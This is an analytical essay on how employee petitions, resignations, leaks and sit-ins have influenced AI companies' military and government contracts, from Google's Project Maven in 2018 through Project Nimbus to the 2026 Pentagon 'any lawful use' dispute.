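# Employee protest and departures as a check on AI companies

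## Why an AI company might have to listen to its staff

Since 2018, people who work at AI companies have repeatedly tried to change what their employers do by signing petitions, criticising the company in public, resigning, threatening to leave together and passing information to outsiders. Most of them have no formal say in the matters they object to. Executives decide which contracts to sign and which systems to release, and a board of directors oversees the executives. The practical test of a protest is therefore whether it changes the company's decision.

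Some writers hope that AI companies will have to listen to their staff, because they expect little from governments. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often have reason to rely on powerful AI companies rather than restrain them, and that pressure from the people who build the systems therefore deserves more attention. But if a company can ignore its staff without harming itself, their objections will restrain it only when they persuade the people in charge.

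### Exit and voice

The usual starting point is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, petition or bargain, which he called voice. In 1984 the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied both ideas to the workplace in *What Do Unions Do?*, using "voice" to mean raising a grievance and getting an answer instead of quitting.

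Exit and voice affect each other. Managers usually listen more carefully to a valued employee who could quickly find another job than to one with nowhere to go. The effect of a threat to resign also depends on whether managers believe it. Suppose a contract is worth $12 million to a company, and 40 engineers, who would each cost $1 million to replace, say they will resign if it goes ahead. If the managers think there is a 10% chance that the engineers mean it, the expected loss is $4 million and the contract goes ahead. If they put the chance at 50%, the expected loss is $20 million and dropping the contract is cheaper.

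Suppose the 40 engineers have left. The company has already lost the $40 million, and cancelling the contract recovers none of it unless some of them would come back. It also has 40 fewer objectors on staff. Hirschman worried that the people who notice a decline first and mind it most are often the first to leave, and that those who remain are less inclined to complain. Loyalty matters in his account partly because it keeps people in place long enough to use their voice. A resignation that has already happened no longer works as a threat, but it can still have an effect if other people look likely to follow or if the person who left talks to outsiders.

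*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's book, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but less so in between. Members with no way out have good reason to organise, and their complaints show leaders where they have gone too far. In the middle, presumably, the members with the best alternatives leave, and the rest are unlikely to follow but not stuck enough to fight. The article concerns politics and public goods, so it is only suggestive about firms. Still, many AI employees are plausibly in that middle group, because they could find another job but would forfeit shares by leaving early or put a work visa at risk.

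### Belfield's explanation, and how it has aged

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the most developed account of why AI staff in particular had influence. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed activism between 2013 and 2019. He wrote less than two years after Google, facing a staff petition, said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military AI programme. He was explaining the influence staff had in that period, and he called the prospects for activism uncertain.

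Much of AI employees' leverage comes from their scarcity. Estimates of the number of AI specialists in the world ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, mostly because there was little agreement on who counted. Pay was clearer evidence of a shortage. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in a 2019 interview that there were not enough researchers to go around, so individual researchers had a lot of power, and the best thing they could do was avoid companies whose results they disagreed with.

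Belfield also pointed to AI researchers' shared professional culture. They went to the same few conferences, published on the same free sites and had some experience of acting together, having boycotted a journal that charged for access and campaigned for the conference NeurIPS to drop its old name. They could also get senior executives and politicians to listen to them. Here Belfield drew on research about "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about a technical subject and want the same policies. Such experts persuade best when the issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they get involved before positions are settled. Belfield expected AI researchers to keep their access but to lose some of the advantage of being early.

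Belfield's "AI community" includes professors, students and campaigners as well as company staff. Several of the successes he lists, such as putting autonomous weapons on the United Nations' agenda, owed a good deal to people no AI company could fire. These successes show that AI experts had influence, but they are weaker evidence that employees did.

For employees, Belfield turned to labour economics. Following Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, he defined bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side if it refuses to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own costs in the meantime. The paper identifies five economic factors that shape bargaining power, and Belfield assessed each of them for AI companies.

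| Factor | Belfield's reading of AI companies in 2020 | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The product or service | Services need constant upkeep, and large firms sell to the public | Staff |
| The structure of bargaining | Few unions; wide use of nondisclosure agreements | Employers |
| The technology of production | Work depends on highly skilled people who are hard to replace | Staff |
| General economic conditions | Demand for AI specialists exceeds supply | Staff |
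| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong, with several public resignations | Staff |

The factors of production and economic conditions determine how long a company could do without the people who object. A firm that employs a few hundred specialists whom its rivals also want to hire cannot keep operating with only a few of them. The structure of bargaining weakens the staff's position. Well-paid staff can afford some time without a salary, but without a union they have nobody to negotiate for them, and a nondisclosure agreement (a contract to keep company information secret) can restrict what they say even after they leave. Belfield's best figure for commitment came from a small survey of British technology workers, in which 16% of those working in AI said they had left a company over products that they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.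 The survey counted departures, so it provides little evidence of whether anyone managed to change a decision by staying.

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, comparing the United States with Japan, found that information technology and the global economy had weakened unions relative to management. The AI staff Belfield described were an exception, largely because their skills were scarce. He listed several things that could end this advantage. Universities were turning out more graduates, and the British government had committed money for 1,000 PhDs. Companies might move from research to routine implementation, which needs skills that are less rare. A bigger workforce that had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less cohesive. But demand for staff could grow as fast as supply, and he left open whether the advantage would last. He did not list the possibility that AI systems would take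 over part of the staff's work.

A harder problem is that the five factors do not separate the protests that worked from those that did not. In 2018 staff at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce also wrote open letters, over their companies' work for US immigration and border agencies, but Belfield does not count these as clear successes. Those companies needed scarce engineers too, and Amazon sells to the public as much as Google does. The factors leave out how much the company would give up by agreeing. In the made-up example above, 40 engineers with a 50% chance of resigning are enough to make the company drop a $12 million contract, but not a $500 million one.

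In an appendix, Belfield goes further and treats staff as a "veto player" in military AI, meaning a party that must agree before anything can change. On this view, the government, management and employees must all consent before AI companies work widely on autonomous weapons. This seems too strong when applied to a firm. A company needs only enough willing people to do the work, not the consent of its whole staff, and Belfield himself describes AI researchers as divided over military work. A minority of willing engineers, or a new team hired for the purpose, would get around the veto.

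Five years later, Reis repeated the explanation based on scarcity and shared culture but added that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened, with some evidence that large AI companies were doing more military work with less opposition from their staff. This was a cautious remark in a position paper, not a measurement. It fits the view, which Reis reports and partly disputes, that highly skilled and mobile employees have little incentive to resist. Belfield had counted the same mobility as a strength. Both can be right, because employees who can leave easily can make a believable threat to do so, but they also find it less trouble to move quietly to another company than to fight.

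### How an objection can cost the company something

There are four main routes from an employee's objection to a changed decision, and they need different things to work.

Employees put pressure on a company most directly by withholding their labour. When they strike, refuse to work on a project or resign, the work slows or stops. Losing ten people who know how to train the company's main model may do more harm than losing a thousand others. A short strike may barely reduce output. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for one day over sexual harassment, and whatever pressure they exerted probably came mostly from the publicity and the prospect of further action.

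Harder recruitment is slower and much more difficult to observe, because the company never meets the people it loses. A doctoral student might hear at a conference that a laboratory treats its critics badly and apply elsewhere. The closest example in Belfield's survey involves a university. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean science university, because they feared that a centre there was working on autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would do no such work. The boycotters could press the university without resigning because they were withholding future cooperation.

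How much bad publicity hurts a company depends on who its customers are. Belfield contrasts Google, which relies on the public using its services, with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients. A newspaper story about a staff revolt can put off consumers who have other options, but a defence ministry may not care, or may even be pleased that management stood firm. An AI company therefore becomes less exposed to this pressure as more of its income comes from governments and other businesses.

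Employees can also influence a company by disclosing things that its directors, regulators and the courts do not know. Someone who tells the board that executives skipped a safety test, or gives a regulator the document that proves it, needs little bargaining power. They can be easy to replace and can act without their colleagues' support. But they must be free to speak, and the recipient must have the power and the will to act. This is also the one case in which leaving may help. A former employee has no job to lose, so a departure that weakens opposition inside the company can improve what outsiders know about it, provided that the person's contracts allow disclosure.

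### Telling whether a protest worked

The result of a protest falls into one of four grades:

- A reversal: the company drops or undoes the decision that staff opposed. Letting a contract run out counts, if the company would otherwise have renewed it.
- A concession: the company keeps the decision but changes its terms, adds a rule or makes a promise.
- No visible change: nothing that an outsider can observe is different. The company may have altered something in private.
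- A lapsed gain: the company grants a reversal or a concession and later withdraws it or fails to carry it out.

The grade given to a case can depend on when it is judged. A promise that looks like a concession in the month of the protest may be a lapsed gain three years later.

The grade does not show whether the staff caused the result, but there are two tests for that. The timing test is whether the company acted after the protest. It is easy to apply and rules out some claims, but companies change their plans all the time, and some changes will follow a petition by chance. The counterfactual test is whether the company would have acted anyway. Nobody can observe this directly, so the evidence has to be indirect. Did the company do the specific thing that staff demanded, or something vaguer? Did it have another motive, such as a new law, a lost bid or a project that was already failing?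 Do internal messages or later testimony mention the protest? Did a similar company with quiet staff do the same thing at the same time?

The KAIST boycott shows that the two tests can give different results. It passes on timing because the university issued its statement soon after the researchers' pledge. But if KAIST had never intended to build autonomous weapons, the researchers obtained a public assurance but did not stop any project.

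The parties' own accounts are not much help either. Belfield writes that the Google walkout "contributed to" the end of forced arbitration for full-time employees, a rule that had sent their disputes to private hearings instead of court. His source is an anniversary post by the walkout's organisers, titled *When We Organize, We Win*. Organisers have a reason to claim credit, and managers have a reason to deny it because admitting that a petition worked would encourage more.

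Both tests will miss some staff influence. A manager who expects staff to revolt over a contract may never propose it, which leaves no protest whose timing can be checked and no decision to assess. Private objections that a company ignores also leave no public trace. The disputes that reach the newspapers are therefore a skewed sample, and it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate staff influence.

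## Petitions against a project: Google in 2018 and 2019

Outsiders usually have to guess why a company did or did not give in to its staff. The 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven is easier to judge, because someone leaked internal emails during the dispute and the executive who ended it told staff why at a meeting.

### What Google had agreed to build

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could identify vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories. The software also let the department track individuals as they came and went. Conger and Cameron broke the news of Google's involvement in March 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. By then the military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State for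 about three months.

Google had won the work in September 2017 through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, rather than directly from the Pentagon. The terms required both sides' consent for any press release. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that executives argued over whether to announce the deal. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that it would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, expected the news to leak eventually and thought it better for Google to release it on its own terms. Google did not announce the deal, so its staff could object only after someone inside the company told them about it.

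Google publicly described its role as small. It said it was providing TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help detect objects in unclassified footage, and "for non-offensive uses only". The internal timeline that The Intercept obtained suggests closer involvement. A Google team had visited an air force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, and were considering how to handle harder tasks the military wanted done. If Google had only supplied free software, its withdrawal would have made little difference, because the Pentagon could have kept using the software.

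### The petition and the resignations

According to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, and concern spread. By late February 2018 people were discussing it on an internal mailing list, and the press had the story within days. Some employees were outraged, while others mainly thought the project raised important ethical questions. Meredith Whittaker, a Google AI researcher who became one of the leaders of the protest, later said that if Google had been able to do this without any internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

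On 4 April the protesters' open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, became public. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The signatories demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News printed both demands in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*.

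Much of the employees' argument was commercial. They wrote that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". Bad publicity and harder recruitment are two of the ways an objection can hurt a company. They did not threaten to strike or resign.

Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, responded by assuring staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military could easily put the technology to those uses once Google delivered it. Greene, Whittaker and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president who helped create the internet, then debated the question three times in one day so that staff around the world could watch. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018) quotes the *New York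 Times* account, in which Greene maintained that Maven was not offensive and Whittaker replied that it was hard to draw a line around how the military would use it. Whittaker had a point, since some drone crews rely on this kind of image analysis to identify the people they fire missiles at.

By May nothing had changed, and some of the protesters had given up on persuading Google. Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) reported that about a dozen were leaving over Maven. Other reports range from "a handful" to "at least a dozen", so there seems to be no exact count. Several of those leaving told Gizmodo that executives had become less open and willing to listen. One had concluded that they could no longer in good faith recommend Google as a place to work. Google had promised an ethics policy within weeks and had not produced it. The petition had nearly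 4,000 signatures but appeared to have had little effect on the company.

A dozen resignations barely reduce the workforce of a company with tens of thousands of employees. If they had an effect, it was by prompting more news stories and raising the possibility that more people would leave. Outside Google, the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started its own petition, and more than 700 academics signed a letter backing the staff. In *An open letter to tell Google*, the sociologist Casilli (2018) describes signing the letter at the invitation of Lilly Irani, a professor in San Diego.

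### Why Google gave way

On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Three people told Gizmodo that Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the work when it was chasing military business more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces the Gizmodo passage.

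The figures cited for how much Google was giving up differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because they measure different things.

| Sum | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $9 million | The size of the contract as Greene described it to staff |
| $15 million over 18 months | Google's share, according to Black's email of September 2017 |
| $25–30 million | The whole deal, according to the same email |
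| $250 million a year | The budget that Black expected if the programme grew |
| $10 billion over 10 years | JEDI, a separate Pentagon cloud contract that Google also wanted |

The Intercept took the $250 million to be revenue that Google expected for itself. But Black wrote that "spend is budgeted" at that level as the programme grows, which could equally mean the Pentagon's total spending, with other contractors receiving part of it.

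Either way, Maven was tiny next to Google's 2017 revenue, which Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) gives as $110 billion. Google's share of the contract as signed was about $10 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of that revenue, and even $250 million would have been under 0.25%. At the earlier made-up figure of $1 million to replace an engineer, a year's revenue from Maven would cover the loss of ten people at its signed size, or 250 people at $250 million, about 6% of those who signed the petition. The profits would cover fewer.

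The business that Maven could lead to might have made the decision harder. Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, and she called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". So the contract was worth more to Google than its price. But that reason for keeping Maven would have been just as strong in June 2018 as when Google signed, because Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI.

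This makes Maven a strong case on the counterfactual test. Google's own sales staff expected the work to grow, which is good evidence that the company would otherwise have continued it. Greene's admission that the backlash did harm is also stronger evidence than an organiser's claim of victory, even though the public learned of it from unnamed attendees. "Backlash" covers press coverage as well as the staff's objections, and the leaked emails had come out only the day before. The two probably can't be separated, because the news stories were largely about the staff revolt and much of what reporters knew came from people inside the company.

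### What the protest did not stop

The signatories had asked Google to cancel Maven immediately, but the company kept working on it for another nine months, until the contract ran out. On the day of the announcement, The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts.

The drone programme continued without Google's engineers. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google had helped the Pentagon with the handover, and its internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. Walker did not explain how Google would be paid for the servers. According to the leaked emails, Amazon had also been involved from early on, and its cloud business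 already had some Maven workloads.

The non-renewal still counts as a reversal, but it changed only who did the work. There is no sign that it stopped or seriously delayed what the military was doing.

Google answered the demand for a policy on 7 June, when Pichai published its AI Principles. Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
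- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so;
- surveillance tools that break international norms;
- anything built for a purpose that goes against generally recognised human rights or international law.

This was a concession, and a narrower one than it may look. A ban on "warfare technology" would clearly have covered Maven, but a ban on technology whose *principal purpose* is injury might not have, because a manager could say that sorting drone footage is meant to save analysts' time. Google had insisted all along that Maven was non-offensive. The signatories had also asked for a policy that Google would enforce, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to it. Google set up internal review bodies, but their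 members were its own employees. Pichai also said the company would keep working with the military in areas such as veterans' health care and search and rescue.

It is also less certain that the petition caused the principles. Google had told reporters in early March, a month before the open letter, that it was developing policies on military uses of machine learning. Staff had already complained internally by then, so they may still deserve some credit. I think the protest determined when the principles appeared and forced Google to mention weapons in them, while management kept control of the wording.

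### JEDI, Dragonfly and the ethics council

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. It added that it would have bid for part of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to split it among several suppliers.

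Google's withdrawal from JEDI, which was worth up to $1 billion a year, would be a larger victory than Maven if only the first reason counted, but the second reason makes that doubtful. Conger and Cameron had pointed out in March that Amazon and Microsoft offered the government cloud products for secret data and Google had nothing similar, so Google may have withdrawn because it expected to lose. Later events also fit the second reason better. The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract divided among several companies, and Google won a share of it, as The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* recounts. The principles were still in force at the time, so it is hard to argue that they kept Google out of JEDI, though they may have given it a respectable reason to leave.

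Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a search engine that would censor results for users in China, came to light in August 2018. Less than two months earlier, the company had promised in its principles not to build technology whose purpose contravened human rights. The promise had evidently not stopped the project or led Google to tell employees about it. Another open letter followed, and Belfield quotes an email in which two anonymous employees circulating it complained that fighting each dubious project in turn amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They wanted a safeguard that did not depend on somebody noticing and organising every time.

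In July 2019, a Google vice president told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. The staff got what they wanted, as they had with Maven, but this time they had far more powerful support. Human rights groups campaigned against the search engine, members of Congress from both parties attacked it, and Vice President Mike Pence publicly called on Google to end it. In the Maven dispute, the US government was the customer and wanted Google to continue. The staff's share of the credit is therefore much harder to establish for Dragonfly.

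The 2019 dispute over an ethics council was shorter. In late March Google announced a panel of outside advisers on AI that included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees petitioned for her removal over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google did not remove her, but it abolished the whole council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it, saying that the panel could not work as intended in the current climate.

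The timing leaves little doubt that the staff's objections mattered, though members of the public and at least one person invited to join the council had also objected. But the staff had asked for a different council, and Google scrapped it altogether. Google gave up very little by doing so. The panel was purely advisory, earned nothing and had barely started, so scrapping it was easier than a long argument over its membership would have been. The decision also left the company without the one outside body that might have commented on how it applied its principles.

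### The pledge goes, in February 2025

Maven made Google cautious about American defence work for some years. The written promise lasted until February 2025, six years and eight months after Pichai published it, when Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including the lines on weapons and surveillance. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), Google replaced the list with a section promising "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

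James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had moved "from a niche research topic in the lab" to a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had meanwhile published shared frameworks that companies could look to. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they believed democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

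Only the last of these seems to explain the change. A company can refuse two uses of a technology that has thousands, and shared frameworks do not require it to delete a stricter rule of its own. But a company that wants to work with democratic governments on national security does have a reason to remove a ban on weapons. Manyika and Hassabis did not make that connection openly, and they never mentioned weapons or surveillance. They did write that Google would consider whether a job needed custom development or only "general purpose, widely-available technology". Walker had relied on much the same distinction in 2019, when he told staff that Maven's new contractor would use only off-the-shelf cloud services.

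So the 2018 principles were a gain that did not last. A published promise that management can rewrite by itself lasts only as long as management wants to keep it, or as long as breaking it would cause the company serious trouble. By 2025 Google's staff were also less able to cause that trouble. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said that Google had learned from the episode and shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan 2026, by a reporter with the same surname) also quotes her as blaming layoffs and cost-cutting for the loss of leverage. This is one former employee's account, but word of Maven had spread through a mailing list. The article appeared in May 2026, shortly after Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

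### The objection that engineers should not make defence policy

Many people who disliked the Maven protest thought that the wrong people were deciding, and were not defending drone strikes. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made this argument in February 2019, when he said that his company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. American voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress funds the Pentagon's programmes and can investigate them. If 4,000 unelected Google employees can keep the best software away from the military, they have changed defence policy without answering for the results. Those results could be bad even by the protesters' standards. Google said that Maven was intended to save lives, and an analyst with poorer tools may be more likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter.

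The staff's letter comes closest to a reply in the sentence "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." On this view, an engineer may refuse to help with something an elected government is entitled to do. The Pentagon had offered Google a contract for Maven, not ordered anyone to work on it, and companies often turn down contracts. Secrecy also weakened the democratic argument in this case. Google had hidden its role behind another contractor, and the Pentagon would not comment on which companies were involved, so voters had little chance to approve or disapprove of the arrangement until employees made it public.

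I find the reply convincing for an engineer who refuses to work on Maven, but less so for the petition. The signatories wanted a permanent rule for the entire company, which would also have bound colleagues who were happy to do the work, some of whom defended Maven in internal debates. Still, a rule at one company does not override the government, which could hire another company and did. That defence depends on the protest reaching only some companies. The Tech Workers Coalition's petition asked Amazon and IBM to refuse to work with the Defense Department as well. If every capable company had agreed, the staff would have had something close to the veto that Belfield attributed to them, and the objection would have been much harder to answer.

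## Protests over military, police and government contracts since Maven

Amazon employees wrote their own open letter within a month of Google's retreat from Project Maven in June 2018, and Microsoft employees wrote one the next winter. Neither company backed down as Google had.

### Face recognition at Amazon and headsets at Microsoft

The Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking the company to stop selling police forces Rekognition, software that matches faces in photographs and video. They also asked it to stop providing cloud services to Palantir, which supplied US immigration officers. That October, an anonymous employee wrote that 450 people had signed the letter. Amazon went on selling Rekognition to the police for almost two more years.

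On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its face-recognition software, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. IBM had announced two days before Amazon that it was leaving the face-recognition business, and Microsoft said the day after Amazon that it would not sell such software to the police until there was a national law. Amazon's pause was a concession, because it was part of what the staff had asked for in their 2018 letter. But it does badly on the counterfactual test, because the letter can't be the reason three companies acted in the same week.

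Microsoft employees protested over HoloLens, a headset that lays computer images over what the wearer sees. In November 2018 the company won a US Army contract worth up to $479 million to adapt it for soldiers. The following February, about 250 employees signed a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and set up an outside ethics board. Satya Nadella replied within days that Microsoft should not withhold technology from elected governments. The protest produced no visible change, and in 2021 the Army ordered the headsets in a deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Microsoft handed the programme to the defence company Anduril in 2025, but only after years of trying to fix headsets that gave soldiers headaches and nausea.

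### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 the Israeli finance ministry chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing, including AI tools, to the country's government and defence establishment. The contract, Project Nimbus, is worth $1.2 billion. According to Google, it runs for seven years, and Israel can extend it to as many as 23.

The contract's reported terms made it unusually hard to protest against. They bar the companies from refusing service to particular Israeli government bodies, including the army, and from stopping work because of a boycott. Employees who sign a petition are asking managers to use their discretion, and if the reports are right, Google's managers had signed much of that discretion away before most of the staff had heard of the project.

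Google has said repeatedly that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or military tasks "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". This resembles its claim that Maven was non-offensive, and there is similar reason to doubt it. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Google's lawyers had worried, at least four months before the company signed the contract, that its services could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank. In February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate credited Nimbus with "phenomenal things" in battle, without giving details.

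Staff first objected in public in October 2021, in an anonymous letter to *The Guardian*. The organisers said more than 90 workers at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. The signatories wanted both companies to pull out of Nimbus and cut ties with the Israeli military. When internal complaints failed, the workers joined outside groups in a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid.

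Google took a harder line with these protesters than it had over Maven. In March 2022 it told Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who had openly opposed the contract, to move to São Paulo within 17 days or lose her job. Koren, who later resigned, called this retaliation, but the National Labor Relations Board, which handles such complaints in the US, dismissed her case for lack of evidence. In March 2024 Google fired a cloud engineer who had shouted at a company event that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide".

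On 16 April 2024, dozens of employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and broadcast the protest live. Police charged nine people with trespassing. Google dismissed 28 employees that week. The organisers counted about 50 dismissals in all. They said some of those dismissed had not taken part, which Google denied. Pichai told staff the same week that the company was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

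The campaign tried to make hiring harder. In June 2024, more than 1,100 people who described themselves as science and engineering students or young workers pledged not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon until the companies left Nimbus. Nobody can tell how many of them would otherwise have applied or been hired. Both companies kept the contract, so the outcome is again graded "no visible change". This time, about 50 people also lost their jobs.

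Occupying an office made the protesters easier to dismiss, because executives could say they were enforcing ordinary rules of conduct. They could also dismiss 50 people without the severe damage that firing 4,000 for signing a letter would have done to the company. Only a little more than 200 Google workers had joined the protest group, so the dismissals may have removed a substantial share of its most active members.

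In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind staff, some 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military customers' access to its technology and to create a new internal body to prevent such access in future. They said they were not taking a position on any particular conflict. *TIME* first reported the letter that August. According to البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024), an Arabic summary of the *TIME* report, four employees said they had received no meaningful reply. Less than six months after *TIME*'s report, Google dropped its written pledge on weapons.

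### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Microsoft made a larger concession in 2025. On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 15 August Microsoft announced a review by outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

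Employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) had been campaigning since 2024 for Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. They interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary event in April 2025, camped on its campus in August and then occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several of them.

The order of events suggests that the press report mattered more than these protests. The review was under way before the camp and the office sit-in began, so neither can have prompted it. In May, after more than a year of staff pressure, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. The main change between May and September was new evidence, for which Smith publicly credited *The Guardian*.

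But the reporters had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company, so some employees probably did help change the decision by disclosing what they knew. The concession was partial, since the Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services.

Microsoft was also able to enforce its usual terms against a customer that had broken them, whereas the Nimbus terms reportedly stop Google and Amazon from withdrawing service. According to *The Guardian*, Microsoft had bid for Nimbus too, but its bid suffered because the company would not accept some of Israel's demands.

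### The Pentagon's ultimatum and the joint letter

The disputes of 2026 began when the Pentagon tried to change its terms for buying AI. In January it gave its AI suppliers 180 days, until 8 July, to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google from agreeing.

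Platformer noted that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was then the only AI contractor with models running on classified networks. The company insisted on two "red lines": no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it dropped them by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. That label would let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Officials also threatened to invoke a wartime production law to force the company to cooperate.

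Anthropic refused on the Thursday. The same day, Google and OpenAI employees published "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter asking their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Early on, about 175 Google employees and nearly 50 OpenAI employees had signed (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*). A few days later, the counts were 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI (WrittenlyHub, *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*). The total eventually approached a thousand (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Workers at Amazon and Microsoft circulated similar letters (HCAMag, *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons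 use*).

The signatories wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". If Google and OpenAI both held out alongside Anthropic, the Pentagon would have to accept the limits or do without three of the strongest suppliers. If only one held out, it would lose the business and the Pentagon would still get what it wanted. Each company therefore had a reason to agree to the Pentagon's terms first, even if its leaders would have preferred that nobody agree. A joint letter could show each company's executives that the other faced the same pressure from its staff, but it could not bind either company. It also did nothing about Elon Musk's xAI, which agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

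### OpenAI signs, then amends

OpenAI gave in within about a day. On the Friday morning, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), the company wanted to enforce them by keeping its models in the cloud, away from devices such as drones, and by having researchers with security clearances watch how the military used the models. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work that same day. It said the deal protected both red lines, but several outside analysts found wide loopholes in it.

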